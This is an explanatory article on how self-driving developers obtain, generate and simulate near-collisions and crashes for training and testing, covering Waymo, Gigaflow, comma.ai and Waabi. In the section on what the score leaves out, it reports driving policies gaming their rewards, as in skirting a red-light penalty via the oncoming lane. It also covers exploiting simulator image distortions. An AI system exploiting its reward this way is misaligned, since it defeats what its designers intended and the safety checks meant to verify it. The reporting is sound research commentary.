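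Most of these hard-braking events can't be near-collisions. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year on those local roads would brake hard about 300 times, and few people nearly crash that often. At these rates, Uber's collection cars would record between 6,000 and 60,000 hard-braking events a month if they reached their target of 2 million miles a month. Even if only a tenth were near-collisions, Uber would have 600 to 6,000 a month, compared with perhaps 10 to 15 crashes.

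Someone has to pick out the real near-collisions from recorded footage. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video. Professional annotators sorted its clips into seven types, with separate labels for collisions, near-collisions and hard braking. About 88% of the clips collected by mining for dangerous events were negative examples, meaning they didn't contain the events being searched for. These clips were still useful, because the model also has to learn when not to raise an alarm.

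The same project built a test set of 888 manually checked clips in ten groups, including animals, cyclists and fog. Each clip lasts nine seconds, and the event occurs at the sixth second. The set totals only 2.2 hours of video, but a fleet might have to drive a very long way to record it.

### Do near-collisions predict crashes?

Near-collisions are a useful substitute for crashes only if they have similar causes and happen in the same places. Li and colleagues tested the second condition. They found that road segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after accounting for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. One merge between two freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California's freeways.

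The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model related the crash rate to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A developer could use hard braking to choose which roads to study, but would be unwise to estimate the number of crashes from it. The hard-braking records also came from a recent month, while the crash records covered the previous ten years.

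The link between hard braking and crashes also depends on where on the road the braking happens. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study that compared hard braking at eight junctions with traffic lights with four and a half years of rear-end crashes. The link was strong for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Braking closer to the line presumably includes many ordinary stops at red lights.

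A correlation between roads also doesn't show that the measure works for comparing drivers, particularly when one of them is software. A cautious new version of a driving system might detect danger sooner, and so brake hard more often and crash less. Another version might rarely brake hard because it fails to notice people.

Researchers also try to estimate crash rates from the most serious near-collisions alone, using extreme value theory. They fit a curve to, say, the shortest times to collision and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs. Salah and colleagues describe recent work that applies this method to road users' movements recorded by autonomous vehicles. The method makes good use of scarce data, but it assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near-collisions, which seems more reasonable for a driver who brakes too late than for one who never looks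 up.

### From a dashcam to a training scene

Even footage of a real near-collision may be in the wrong format for training. Most dashcams have one forward-facing camera, whereas many driving policies need several views. *OpenLongTail*, a July 2026 project by researchers at Texas A&M University, NVIDIA and elsewhere, generates the missing views. Its software estimates how the camera moved and how far away everything in the picture was, then works out where the visible objects would appear in side and rear views. For the rear views it uses earlier frames, which show what the car has since driven past. A video-generation model fills in the rest of each view.

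The project tested whether the generated views were good enough for training NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 model. The model crashed in 58.8% of the scored long-tail events in AlpaSim before any extra training, and in none after training that included generated views. Its average driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real footage from all the cameras.

Extra training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving examples, without the long-tail material, accounted for most of the fall in collisions, cutting the rate to 11.1%. The percentages fit a total of only 17 or 18 scored events, so the long-tail material reduced the number of collisions from two to zero. A model that crashes in 15% of such events would have about a 5% chance of getting through 18 without a crash.

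More footage didn't always help, either. Adding converted recordings from Waymo made the model better around cyclists and unusual vehicles but worse at complex junctions. The researchers traced this to what the recordings contained. NVIDIA's set had 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, and Waymo's had none.

The results support converting existing footage, but they concern work zones, cyclists and odd vehicles, which don't necessarily involve near-collisions. The project also converted ordinary dashcam clips, but only to show that the resulting pictures looked plausible. A near-collision is harder to convert because the danger may come from the side. If a car approaches from outside the dashcam's view, any position the generator gives it there is a guess.

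### The curse of rarity

Simply adding near-collisions to a huge collection of data may not be enough, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They define the curse of rarity as the problem that dangerous events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most data contains almost no information about them. They note that the usual methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

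As in Mobileye's calculation, the problem is noise. Suppose that uneventful moments push a network's parameters in no consistent direction. Their average contribution is zero, but they still add random scatter to each training step. Dropping them leaves the average push unchanged and makes it much less noisy:

variance using all moments ≥ variance using only critical moments / P(critical)

If one moment in a million is critical, the first variance is at least a million times the second.

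The factor of a million depends on two assumptions. The first is that a policy learns nothing on average from uneventful moments, which is false if it still has to learn to stay in its lane. The second is that whether a moment is critical doesn't affect how much an example from it changes the parameters. Liu and Feng expect this to hold best early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. They present both assumptions as ways to simplify the theorem.

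Selecting the critical moments is difficult too. The 2022 preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* warned that crashes alone may not be enough. The network also needs near misses, so that training can reward avoiding a crash as well as penalise crashing. Even a recording of a crash may contain many seconds in which nothing is wrong yet.

### Teaching background cars to cause trouble

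Liu, Feng and others had already used this idea to test autonomous vehicles. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, appeared in *Nature* in 2023. It trains the traffic around the vehicle under test and does not change the vehicle's own driving policy.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues start with a simulator whose traffic behaves like recorded traffic. At each moment, a formula cautiously estimates the chance of a crash within roughly the next second. The method removes moments without such danger and joins the rest, so that training uses the outcome of a run to adjust only the decisions that could have affected it.

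They first tried this on a simpler task, in which up to eight background cars learned to make the test vehicle crash. The method discarded 99.3% of all moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used every moment, made no progress, while the dense version learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars surrounded the test vehicle, leaving it nowhere to go.

Crashes like this can't give a realistic crash rate, because real drivers rarely gang up on another driver. In the full method, almost all traffic therefore behaves naturally. At selected moments, the most dangerous nearby car has a learned probability of making a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. An earlier version, described in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), also changed natural traffic only occasionally, but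 it used hand-written rules to choose the changes.

The method then corrects for having made danger more common. Suppose that real drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, the trained car does so in one out of 10, and half of these manoeuvres cause a crash. Then 1,000 simulated encounters produce 100 dangerous manoeuvres and 50 crashes. Each crash was 1,000 times more likely than in real traffic, so it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.05 crashes per 1,000 encounters, or one in 20,000. This is the same rate as in real traffic, which would have needed a million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

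In general, if *x* is everything that the background traffic did in a run, the estimate from *n* runs is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

P is the probability of that behaviour in natural traffic, q is its probability in the test, and crash(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle crashed and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) as long as every behaviour that could cause a crash in natural traffic can also occur in the test.

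In this version, the background cars get no points for causing crashes. They lose points when a crash has a large weight, because one such crash can greatly change the estimate. They therefore learn to frequently create the conflicts most likely to cause crashes in natural traffic.

### How much faster the tests are

Feng and colleagues measured how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. Ordinary testing has to produce about 30 crashes to reach that precision, which took 190 million runs of 400 metres each on a simulated two-lane motorway. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout and about 940-fold for 25 km trips. The weighted results also matched natural traffic in crash types, impact speeds and near misses.

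They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other traffic was virtual, so dangerous manoeuvres put no other drivers at risk. A simulator followed the car's position and sent the virtual vehicles to its software as if they were on the road. The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one. Ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, which makes the new method more than 100,000 times faster.

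These savings apply to measuring a crash rate and don't mean a car learns to drive 100,000 times faster. The experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. A virtual car doesn't reflect a laser pulse or disappear in glare, so the track tests couldn't measure how reliably the sensors detect real traffic. The paper suggests using the generated near misses for training but leaves that to future work.

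Training on generated near-collisions usually requires reinforcement learning. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) uses generated cut-ins, merges and sudden braking, and notes that they can't be used for imitation learning because no human drove through them. The policy therefore has to learn how to avoid a collision without human examples.

More recent work tries to make drivers in generated crashes behave more like people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which divides a crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, makes an emergency response and collides. A generator that only steers one car into another can leave out the noticing and the emergency response, so the policy would train against drivers who never try to avoid a crash. CrashSim matched the timing of real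 crashes more closely than competing methods. The researchers also compared its reaction times and braking with those in real crashes, so the generated crashes depend on real ones for both design and evaluation.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Developers can also get realistic dangerous situations by recreating past crashes. In 2021, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

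Software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights avoids starting many of these conflicts, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The software's responses are a better test, but they depend on how accurately the researchers reconstructed the last few seconds before each crash, and crash records often lack details of how everyone was moving. The sensor readings were also simulated.

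Waymo's larger programme of collision avoidance tests uses the same simulator but gets most of its sensor data from staged encounters. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that drivers act out a conflict safely on a closed track while a Waymo car records it. Engineers then change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the simulator to make the situation more urgent. Mannequins replace people where the danger would be too great, and fully simulated scenes cover situations a track can't reproduce, such as those involving trams.

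The software has to do at least as well as a model of a sober human who is looking at the danger. Waymo based the model's reaction times on recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts the best result, an advantage no real driver has. In the reconstructed fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it took the role of the responding driver.

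Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 of these tests, about half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. It compared the software with the model in 35 groups of similar conflicts, so that good results in one group couldn't hide bad results in another. The software passed on both collisions and serious injuries, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the scores, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

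To check the simulator against reality, Waymo repeats about 70 of the tests on a track with mannequins before each launch, and requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. But the programme leaves out sensor failures and any second crash that an evasive manoeuvre might cause, so a car that swerves around a cyclist and is then hit by a van in the next lane can still pass.

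### What generated conflicts take from the road

Waymo found gaps in its test library by comparing it with real driving. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 occasions on which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided while responding to another road user. The library didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't include. Simulation worked well for repeating and varying these events once Waymo had found them in real driving.

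Recordings also show how common each danger is. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than around Chandler, and fast scooters or skateboards close to the car were 17 times more common in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo used these counts to decide which tests to add. But it doesn't weight its 13,000 scenarios by frequency, so their results can't give a crash rate.

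Dense reinforcement learning gives a crash rate, but the rate is only as accurate as the method's model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the part of the estimate that comes from cut-ins will be three times too low. More simulated tests would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias. Measuring how often a manoeuvre occurs to within 30% takes about 30 occurrences, by the same arithmetic as for crashes, so a manoeuvre that occurs once every million miles requires about 30 million miles of observation. A large fleet can collect that in days, and Uber's collection cars would take 15 months if they met their target.

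Human reactions are harder to measure. When a Waymo test driver takes over, the company simulates what the software would have done and checks whether the car would have overlapped with anyone's recorded position. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the simulation sometimes also has to model how other people would have reacted, because a cyclist, for example, might have stopped and turned an apparent collision into a near miss. If the modeled people are too alert, the software looks safer than it is, and if they are too oblivious, the simulation counts collisions that real people would have helped avoid.

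Waymo bases its models of how people behave on the road partly on recordings of everyday driving and partly on research into braking and reaction times, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). But people rarely make emergency manoeuvres in everyday driving, so a model fitted mainly to it has to extrapolate to the last second before impact. Recorded near-collisions include that second, and a few thousand of them could improve a simulator more than millions of miles in which nobody had to react, if they were measured well enough to show when each person noticed the danger and what they did next.

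## Driving policies trained in simulation

Dense reinforcement learning trains the traffic around a car, but the same kind of trial and error can also train the car's own policy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple without any recordings of people driving. The policy practised for 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, then beat the best earlier systems on three public tests, two of which use scenes recorded on real roads.

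The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight processors. Its reported cost was under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. Tesla's customers drive a billion miles with FSD in about five weeks, so a large fleet can match the simulated distance. But a driving policy can't learn which actions cause crashes by repeatedly crashing real cars.

### Many copies of one driver

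Gigaflow relies on self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go the same way. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a similar driving simulator, points out that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes.

Each Gigaflow world is a road map with up to 150 road users, and 38,400 worlds run at once. Gigaflow represents cars, cyclists and pedestrians as rectangles of different sizes and renders no images. One network controls all the road users. For each one, it receives the positions, sizes and speeds of others nearby, the lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights, but not where the others are going. About three times a second, it adjusts that road user's forward and sideways acceleration.

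A vehicle earns a point for each waypoint it reaches, and much smaller amounts for moving forward and keeping to its lane. It loses points for hitting something, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, reversing, or braking and turning uncomfortably hard. The penalty for a collision is

α + 0.1 × speed

Speed is in metres per second, and α is a random number between 0 and 3 that varies by vehicle. A driver with α = 3 loses five points for a collision at 20 m/s (45 mph). A driver with α = 0 loses only half a point for bumping another car at 5 m/s, which is less than a waypoint is worth.

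Most of the other weights vary too, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each vehicle has access to its own weights but not to those of other vehicles, so the policy has to cope with all of these drivers. The researchers also had up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to detect other traffic, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

The choice of training moments mattered even with almost unlimited practice. Like dense reinforcement learning, Gigaflow discards most moments, about 80%, and trains on those that went noticeably better or worse than the network predicted. In a smaller experiment without this filter, the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

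Some skills took a lot of practice. In one exercise, a blocked road forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the farthest lane managed the merge only some of the time after about 3 million km of training, but they all managed it reliably after about 90 million km.

### What the benchmark scores compare

All three tests are closed-loop, with scores out of 100. On nuPlan, which uses recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, the Gigaflow policy scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.2, against 94.3. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers devised a formula for one. On CARLA, a simulator with invented towns, the policy averaged 94.7 over three sets of routes, against 88.3.

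Some of the systems the Gigaflow policy beat had not learned from people. The best earlier system on CARLA was a hand-written program, and on nuPlan a hand-designed planner was only 0.1 points behind the previous best. The clearest comparison with imitation is on Waymax, where a policy trained to imitate drivers in Waymo's dataset collided in 4.6% of scenes and left the road in 1.1%. The Gigaflow policy did each in 0.43%. The difference is large, especially since the imitating policy had trained on the same kind of scenes used in the test.

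Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that the policy drove "amidst human drivers", which overstates how realistic the tests were. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax start where real cars were, and in Waymax they also follow the real cars' paths. But a simple formula for keeping a safe distance controls their speed, so neither test shows how real drivers would react to the policy. The scenes are also short, lasting 8 to 14 seconds and covering less than 100 metres.

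The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a car following the formula drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. At under 100 metres per scene, the policy drove less than 4,410 km in total, so it caused at least one avoidable collision about every 880 km. Waymo's dataset over-represents busy interactions, so the rate on ordinary streets would presumably be lower.

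### Three million kilometres between incidents

In long drives inside Gigaflow, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the researchers cite a US average of one police-reported crash every 829,000 km, and as many as one crash every 24,800 km in San Francisco. Their definition of an incident is stricter, since it includes even the slightest contact.

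But every other driver in this test was a copy of the same policy, and the researchers had set all the copies to drive cautiously. They also removed the random variation in how vehicles respond to steering and braking, used ordinary traffic-light timings, and made each driver perceive its vehicle as 10 cm larger on every side. The distance and time imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, at which collisions are much easier to avoid. The 3 million km show that cautious copies very rarely collide with each other, which is useful for simulating traffic, but they are a poor guide to how often the policy would collide with human drivers.

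### Practising recoveries

Practice in simulation addresses covariate shift because the policy makes mistakes and can learn to recover from them, while careful human drivers don't provide examples of such recoveries. The policy has to drive during training, but the training doesn't have to use reinforcement learning.

comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, tested this directly. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compared three versions of a policy that steers from camera images. One imitated recordings in the usual way. The other two practised in simulators built from recordings. One of these simulators warps recorded images to show the view from a slightly different position, and the other is a world model that generates new images.

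Training in the simulators requires a correct path from positions that no human driver was in. comma.ai gets it from a second model, which is given a short stretch of the original recording from a few seconds later and plans a path from the car's current position to where the human driver ended up. The policy learns to reproduce this path without access to the later recording, so it learns to recover from those positions by imitation, with no reward.

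The researchers then tested all three versions in a fourth environment, a conventional simulator called MetaDrive. The version trained only on recordings settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The two versions that had practised passed all 24 lane-position tests and completed 20 and 19 of the 20 lane changes. In open-loop evaluation, however, the version trained only on recordings had the smallest error, at 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the policy that performed worst in MetaDrive.

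Both versions that practised in simulation also worked on real roads. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users made 40,026 trips with the world-model version, using it for 52% of the distance, and 47,047 trips with the image-warping version, using it for 48%. This is good evidence that steering learned in a simulator can transfer to the road. Drivers supervised the system and chose when to use it, so these figures don't measure safety. Conventional cruise control handled speed, so the result covers keeping and changing lanes but not braking for a pedestrian or giving way.

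Waymo had combined imitation with reinforcement learning several years earlier. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to maximise

expected reward + λ × log-likelihood of the human drivers' actions

The reward only penalised getting too close to other road users or the edge of the road. The policy learned the rest of human-like driving from the second term, which was weighted by λ. It therefore relied on the recordings in familiar situations and more on the reward in rare ones, where it had few examples to imitate.

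The researchers trained driving policies on the hardest 10% of scenes, using a difficulty ranking that Bronstein and colleagues had developed at Waymo. In the hardest 1% of test scenes, the policy trained by ordinary imitation caused a collision or left the road 5.8% of the time. The failure rate was 4.3% for reinforcement learning alone and 4.2% for a form of imitation that includes training in simulation. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning reduced the rate to 2.6%, which is 38% lower than the best of the other methods.

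The advantage disappeared on the full range of scenes, where the combined policy failed 2.8% of the time and imitation with practice failed 2.5%. The combined policy also covered 88% of the distance the human drivers did, compared with 97% for imitation with practice, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Reinforcement learning alone covered 71% and tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly.

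These results suggest that recordings are enough to teach most ordinary driving, and that simulated practice helps most when examples are scarce. But the other traffic in the simulator repeated its recorded movements, so it couldn't react to the policy's car. Of 40 failures of the combined policy that the researchers examined, 15 were collisions in which another road user hit the policy's car because the car wasn't where the human driver had been. Self-play avoids this problem because all the traffic can respond.

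### From boxes to camera images

Gigaflow leaves out perception almost entirely, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge they tested the policy only in simulation. Their results are therefore evidence about deciding what to do once the location of everything around the car is known.

General Motors has described a way to connect this kind of training to a car's sensors. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes Boxworld, a fast mode of the company's simulator that keeps the positions and speeds of road users and the rules of the road but leaves out details such as puddles and potholes. Boxworld runs 50,000 times faster than real time and simulates 1,000 km of driving per second on one processor. That is about four times Gigaflow's speed per processor, though GM may have used newer hardware.

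A policy first learns in Boxworld by reinforcement learning. GM then runs the same scenes in two modes at once, as boxes and as detailed simulated sensor readings. The trained policy sees the boxes and acts as a teacher. A second model, the student, sees only the sensor readings and learns to make the same choices. GM calls this on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means the student drives, so it also learns from the teacher how to recover from its own mistakes.

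Distillation saves a lot of expensive sensor simulation. Snyder says that 30 minutes of distillation can teach the student as much as 12 hours of reinforcement learning would. But the student can't copy decisions that depend on something its sensors don't detect. If the teacher is given the position of a child hidden behind a van and brakes, the student's example shows only a car braking for a van. The student might learn to drive cautiously around vans in general, or to brake at odd moments.

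Snyder presents all this as research towards "the final 1% of autonomy". He names no product that drives this way and gives no collision rate for the student. GM expects to keep using recordings. Its researchers add a measure of the model's uncertainty that flags confusing scenes for engineers to study and add to the training data. Snyder lists the balance between simulated and real driving among the open questions.

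University and company researchers spent much of 2026 trying to include vision in self-play itself. Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Pictura* that simulators with realistic images are far too slow to run the number of worlds self-play needs, so they draw only simple shapes and lines from the driver's viewpoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses simple camera-like views. In its training method, the policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy gets into. Another project, TerraTransfer, connects a self-play policy to a vision network already trained on real images, according to *SHRED* (2026).

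A policy can learn from simple drawings that a lorry blocks its view, which a list of positions doesn't show. But to train it to recognise a pedestrian in rain or against a low sun, developers still need real images or a simulator that reproduces them well, such as the one Waymo uses to generate sensor readings.

### What the score leaves out

A policy trained by reward learns whatever earns points, which may differ from what its designers wanted. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports several examples from the University of Tartu in Estonia. The researchers followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their policies scored 17 to 30 out of 100 for driving on the CARLA tests, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow.

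The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the car's own lane. Some cars avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line into the junction. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest arose because the researchers' rule differed from CARLA's on cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

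The policy also failed to learn who should give way. In 63 test encounters, a car on a main road met one on a side road marked with a yield line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. At crossings with a pedestrian waiting, the car stopped 39% of the time.

A driving policy that learns only from copies of itself can adopt conventions that human drivers don't follow. A city of identical cars could safely let the side road go first, because every car would share that convention. But a human driver on the side road would stop and wait, and one on the main road would keep going. More practice among copies wouldn't necessarily fix this, because training does little to change a policy that never collides.

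Sisask and colleagues' results don't refute Gigaflow's, because their networks had about a tenth as many parameters and were trained on between 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Sisask and colleagues also gave no reward for yielding at the line, partly because they couldn't find a general way to determine whether a car had yielded. Their better policy avoided vehicles and pedestrians on CARLA about as well as Gigaflow's. But the failures show how much a policy's behavior depends on details of the reward, and many rules of human driving are hard to write as a score.

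Gigaflow's policy only partly resembles human drivers. In a Waymo test of how realistically simulated traffic moves, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained on recordings, 0.72 for recorded human driving, and 0.50 for traffic that never moved. *SHRED* points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians obey the same physics as its cars, so they can't turn on the spot or step sideways. *SHRED* gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving and their own rewards.

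Researchers can also use recordings to teach policies human driving conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards a self-play policy for driving as a model of human drivers would. PlusAI, which develops autonomous trucks, starts with more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and adds self-play for difficult encounters, according to its post *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, PlusAI might order 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. A separate safety layer checks each path for collisions before the truck follows it. PlusAI doesn't report how much self-play improved its trucks.

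Policies can exploit faults in a learned simulator too. At comma.ai, the warped images had distortions that grew as the car moved further from its recorded position. The policy learned to infer the correct steering from these distortions, which don't exist on a real road. Goff and colleagues reduced this by limiting how much information the vision network could pass on. Their world model had a different fault. When they set the car to move half a metre sideways, the images showed a slightly smaller movement. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that errors and biases in a world model affect any policy trained inside it.

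A policy can fail simply because the vehicle responds differently from the one it was trained on. Sisask and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, CARLA, where the policies made almost no progress until the researchers randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration during training. Similarly, comma.ai varies steering delay and wind in its simulators so that the policy can cope with different cars.

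Developers who use self-play don't need human examples for the policy to imitate, but they still need to observe real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their Gigaflow policy on artificial maps, then needed recordings from nuPlan and Waymo to test how well it handled real street layouts. The Tartu team needed an accurate map of 436 km of lanes to prepare for its own streets.

### Waabi's trucks and the 99.7% claim

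Waabi, a Canadian company founded by Raquel Urtasun, has built its business around simulation. Waabi says its simulator, Waabi World, trains and tests the software that drives its trucks. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that simulation would be "a very big part of the evidence" that the trucks can operate without a safety driver. The claim depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company measures this. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, runs the same version of its software there, and compares the truck's simulated path with the real one:

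realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, scored 99.7% for realism. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi CEO Raquel Urtasun explains that this means the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 cm when a truck advances 30 metres.

This is a better test than checking whether the images look real, because it covers the whole system, including the sensors, the behaviour of other traffic and delays in the truck's computer. But a high average score can hide an important error. Suppose a real truck drives 600 metres in 20 seconds and swerves one metre to avoid a piece of tyre, while the simulated truck goes straight on. If the score measures error relative to distance travelled, as Urtasun's example suggests, the simulation would still score above 99.8%.

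The five examples in Urtasun's post are all ordinary lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, and she doesn't say how many tests Waabi ran. Each test also needs a real drive to copy, so Waabi can compare thousands of merges but can't safely stage a high-speed pile-up to check the simulated one. The score therefore supports using the simulator for normal motorway driving much more than for the emergencies that make simulation attractive.

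Waabi narrows this gap with what it calls mixed reality testing, in which a real truck on a real road responds to simulated traffic. The brakes, tyres and steering are real, so the simulator doesn't have to model them, but it still has to make the simulated drivers behave like people.

In September 2026, Waabi said that a truck had driven 300 miles autonomously on a route it had never practised in simulation, without new road data, according to MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training*. Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of mapping and simulating each route in detail first. If the software can handle new motorways this way, Waabi could expand much faster. The run is only weak evidence of safety, though, because a truck that needed help once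 every 1,000 miles on average would still have about a 74% chance of completing 300 miles without help.

Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, expected the company's trucks to be working across the southern United States by 2027, once Volvo had finished its technical validation (Nichols, *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, 2026). Volvo (2026) announced the start of autonomous operation for a first customer, Warp, in Texas in October. By December the trucks were also carrying cement for data centres there (Nichols, *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, 2026).

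Waabi still uses recordings of real driving to build its realism tests, and it is among the partners for Uber's recorded trips.

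## Waymo's learned simulator

In the Hacker News argument, Waymo was the usual example of a developer that generates the scenes it lacks. It went much further in February 2026, when it announced the Waymo World Model. This simulator can produce camera and lidar readings for events its cars have never recorded, such as meeting an elephant on the road. It can do this because Google DeepMind had already trained the underlying model on ordinary video, a kind of data that neither side had been arguing about.

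Waymo's earlier simulators relied more on its own drives and on detailed modelling. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo is using AI to simulate autonomous vehicle camera data*, Carcraft imitated the materials in a scene closely enough for simulated lidar and radar to behave realistically, which took a great deal of computation. SurfelGAN, a simpler system, rebuilt streets from recorded lidar and camera data, then used a neural network to turn the result into realistic images. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes a tool that simulated whole journeys, such as an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. The tool drew on more than 20 million autonomous miles, crash records and studies of ordinary drivers.

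### Where a recording runs out

When a car drives differently from the recording, a replay can't adjust its traffic or camera views to match. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares this to stepping into a video. Waymo calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical for rare events that are hard to test on real roads, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. It also uses such simulation to find some edge cases before its cars encounter them.

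Other research supports the preference for closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving methods and found no correlation between how closely they matched recorded human paths and how well they scored in closed-loop driving, though seven methods are too few to rule out a weak correlation.

A simulator can avoid part of the problem by rebuilding the recorded street in three dimensions. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft coloured blobs. The software adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. The simulator can then produce a convincing image even if the simulated car moves a little to one side.

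The images get much worse further from the original path. If a parked van hid part of the pavement from every recorded position, the software has no evidence of what was behind it, and may show a hole or a smear there when the car swings wide. Blobs that looked right from the original path can turn out to float in mid-air. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a simulator similar to Waymo's, lists blur, ghost images, missing areas and false shapes among the results. This is a serious weakness in emergency tests, because a car that swerves to avoid a crash leaves the recorded path just when the images matter most.

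A generative model fills these gaps with plausible detail, so the invented pavement may differ from the real one. This matters little when engineers are testing how the car behaves on similar streets, but more when they want to know what would have happened on that particular street.

### What the World Model generates

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model. Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. The scene stays largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back about one minute.

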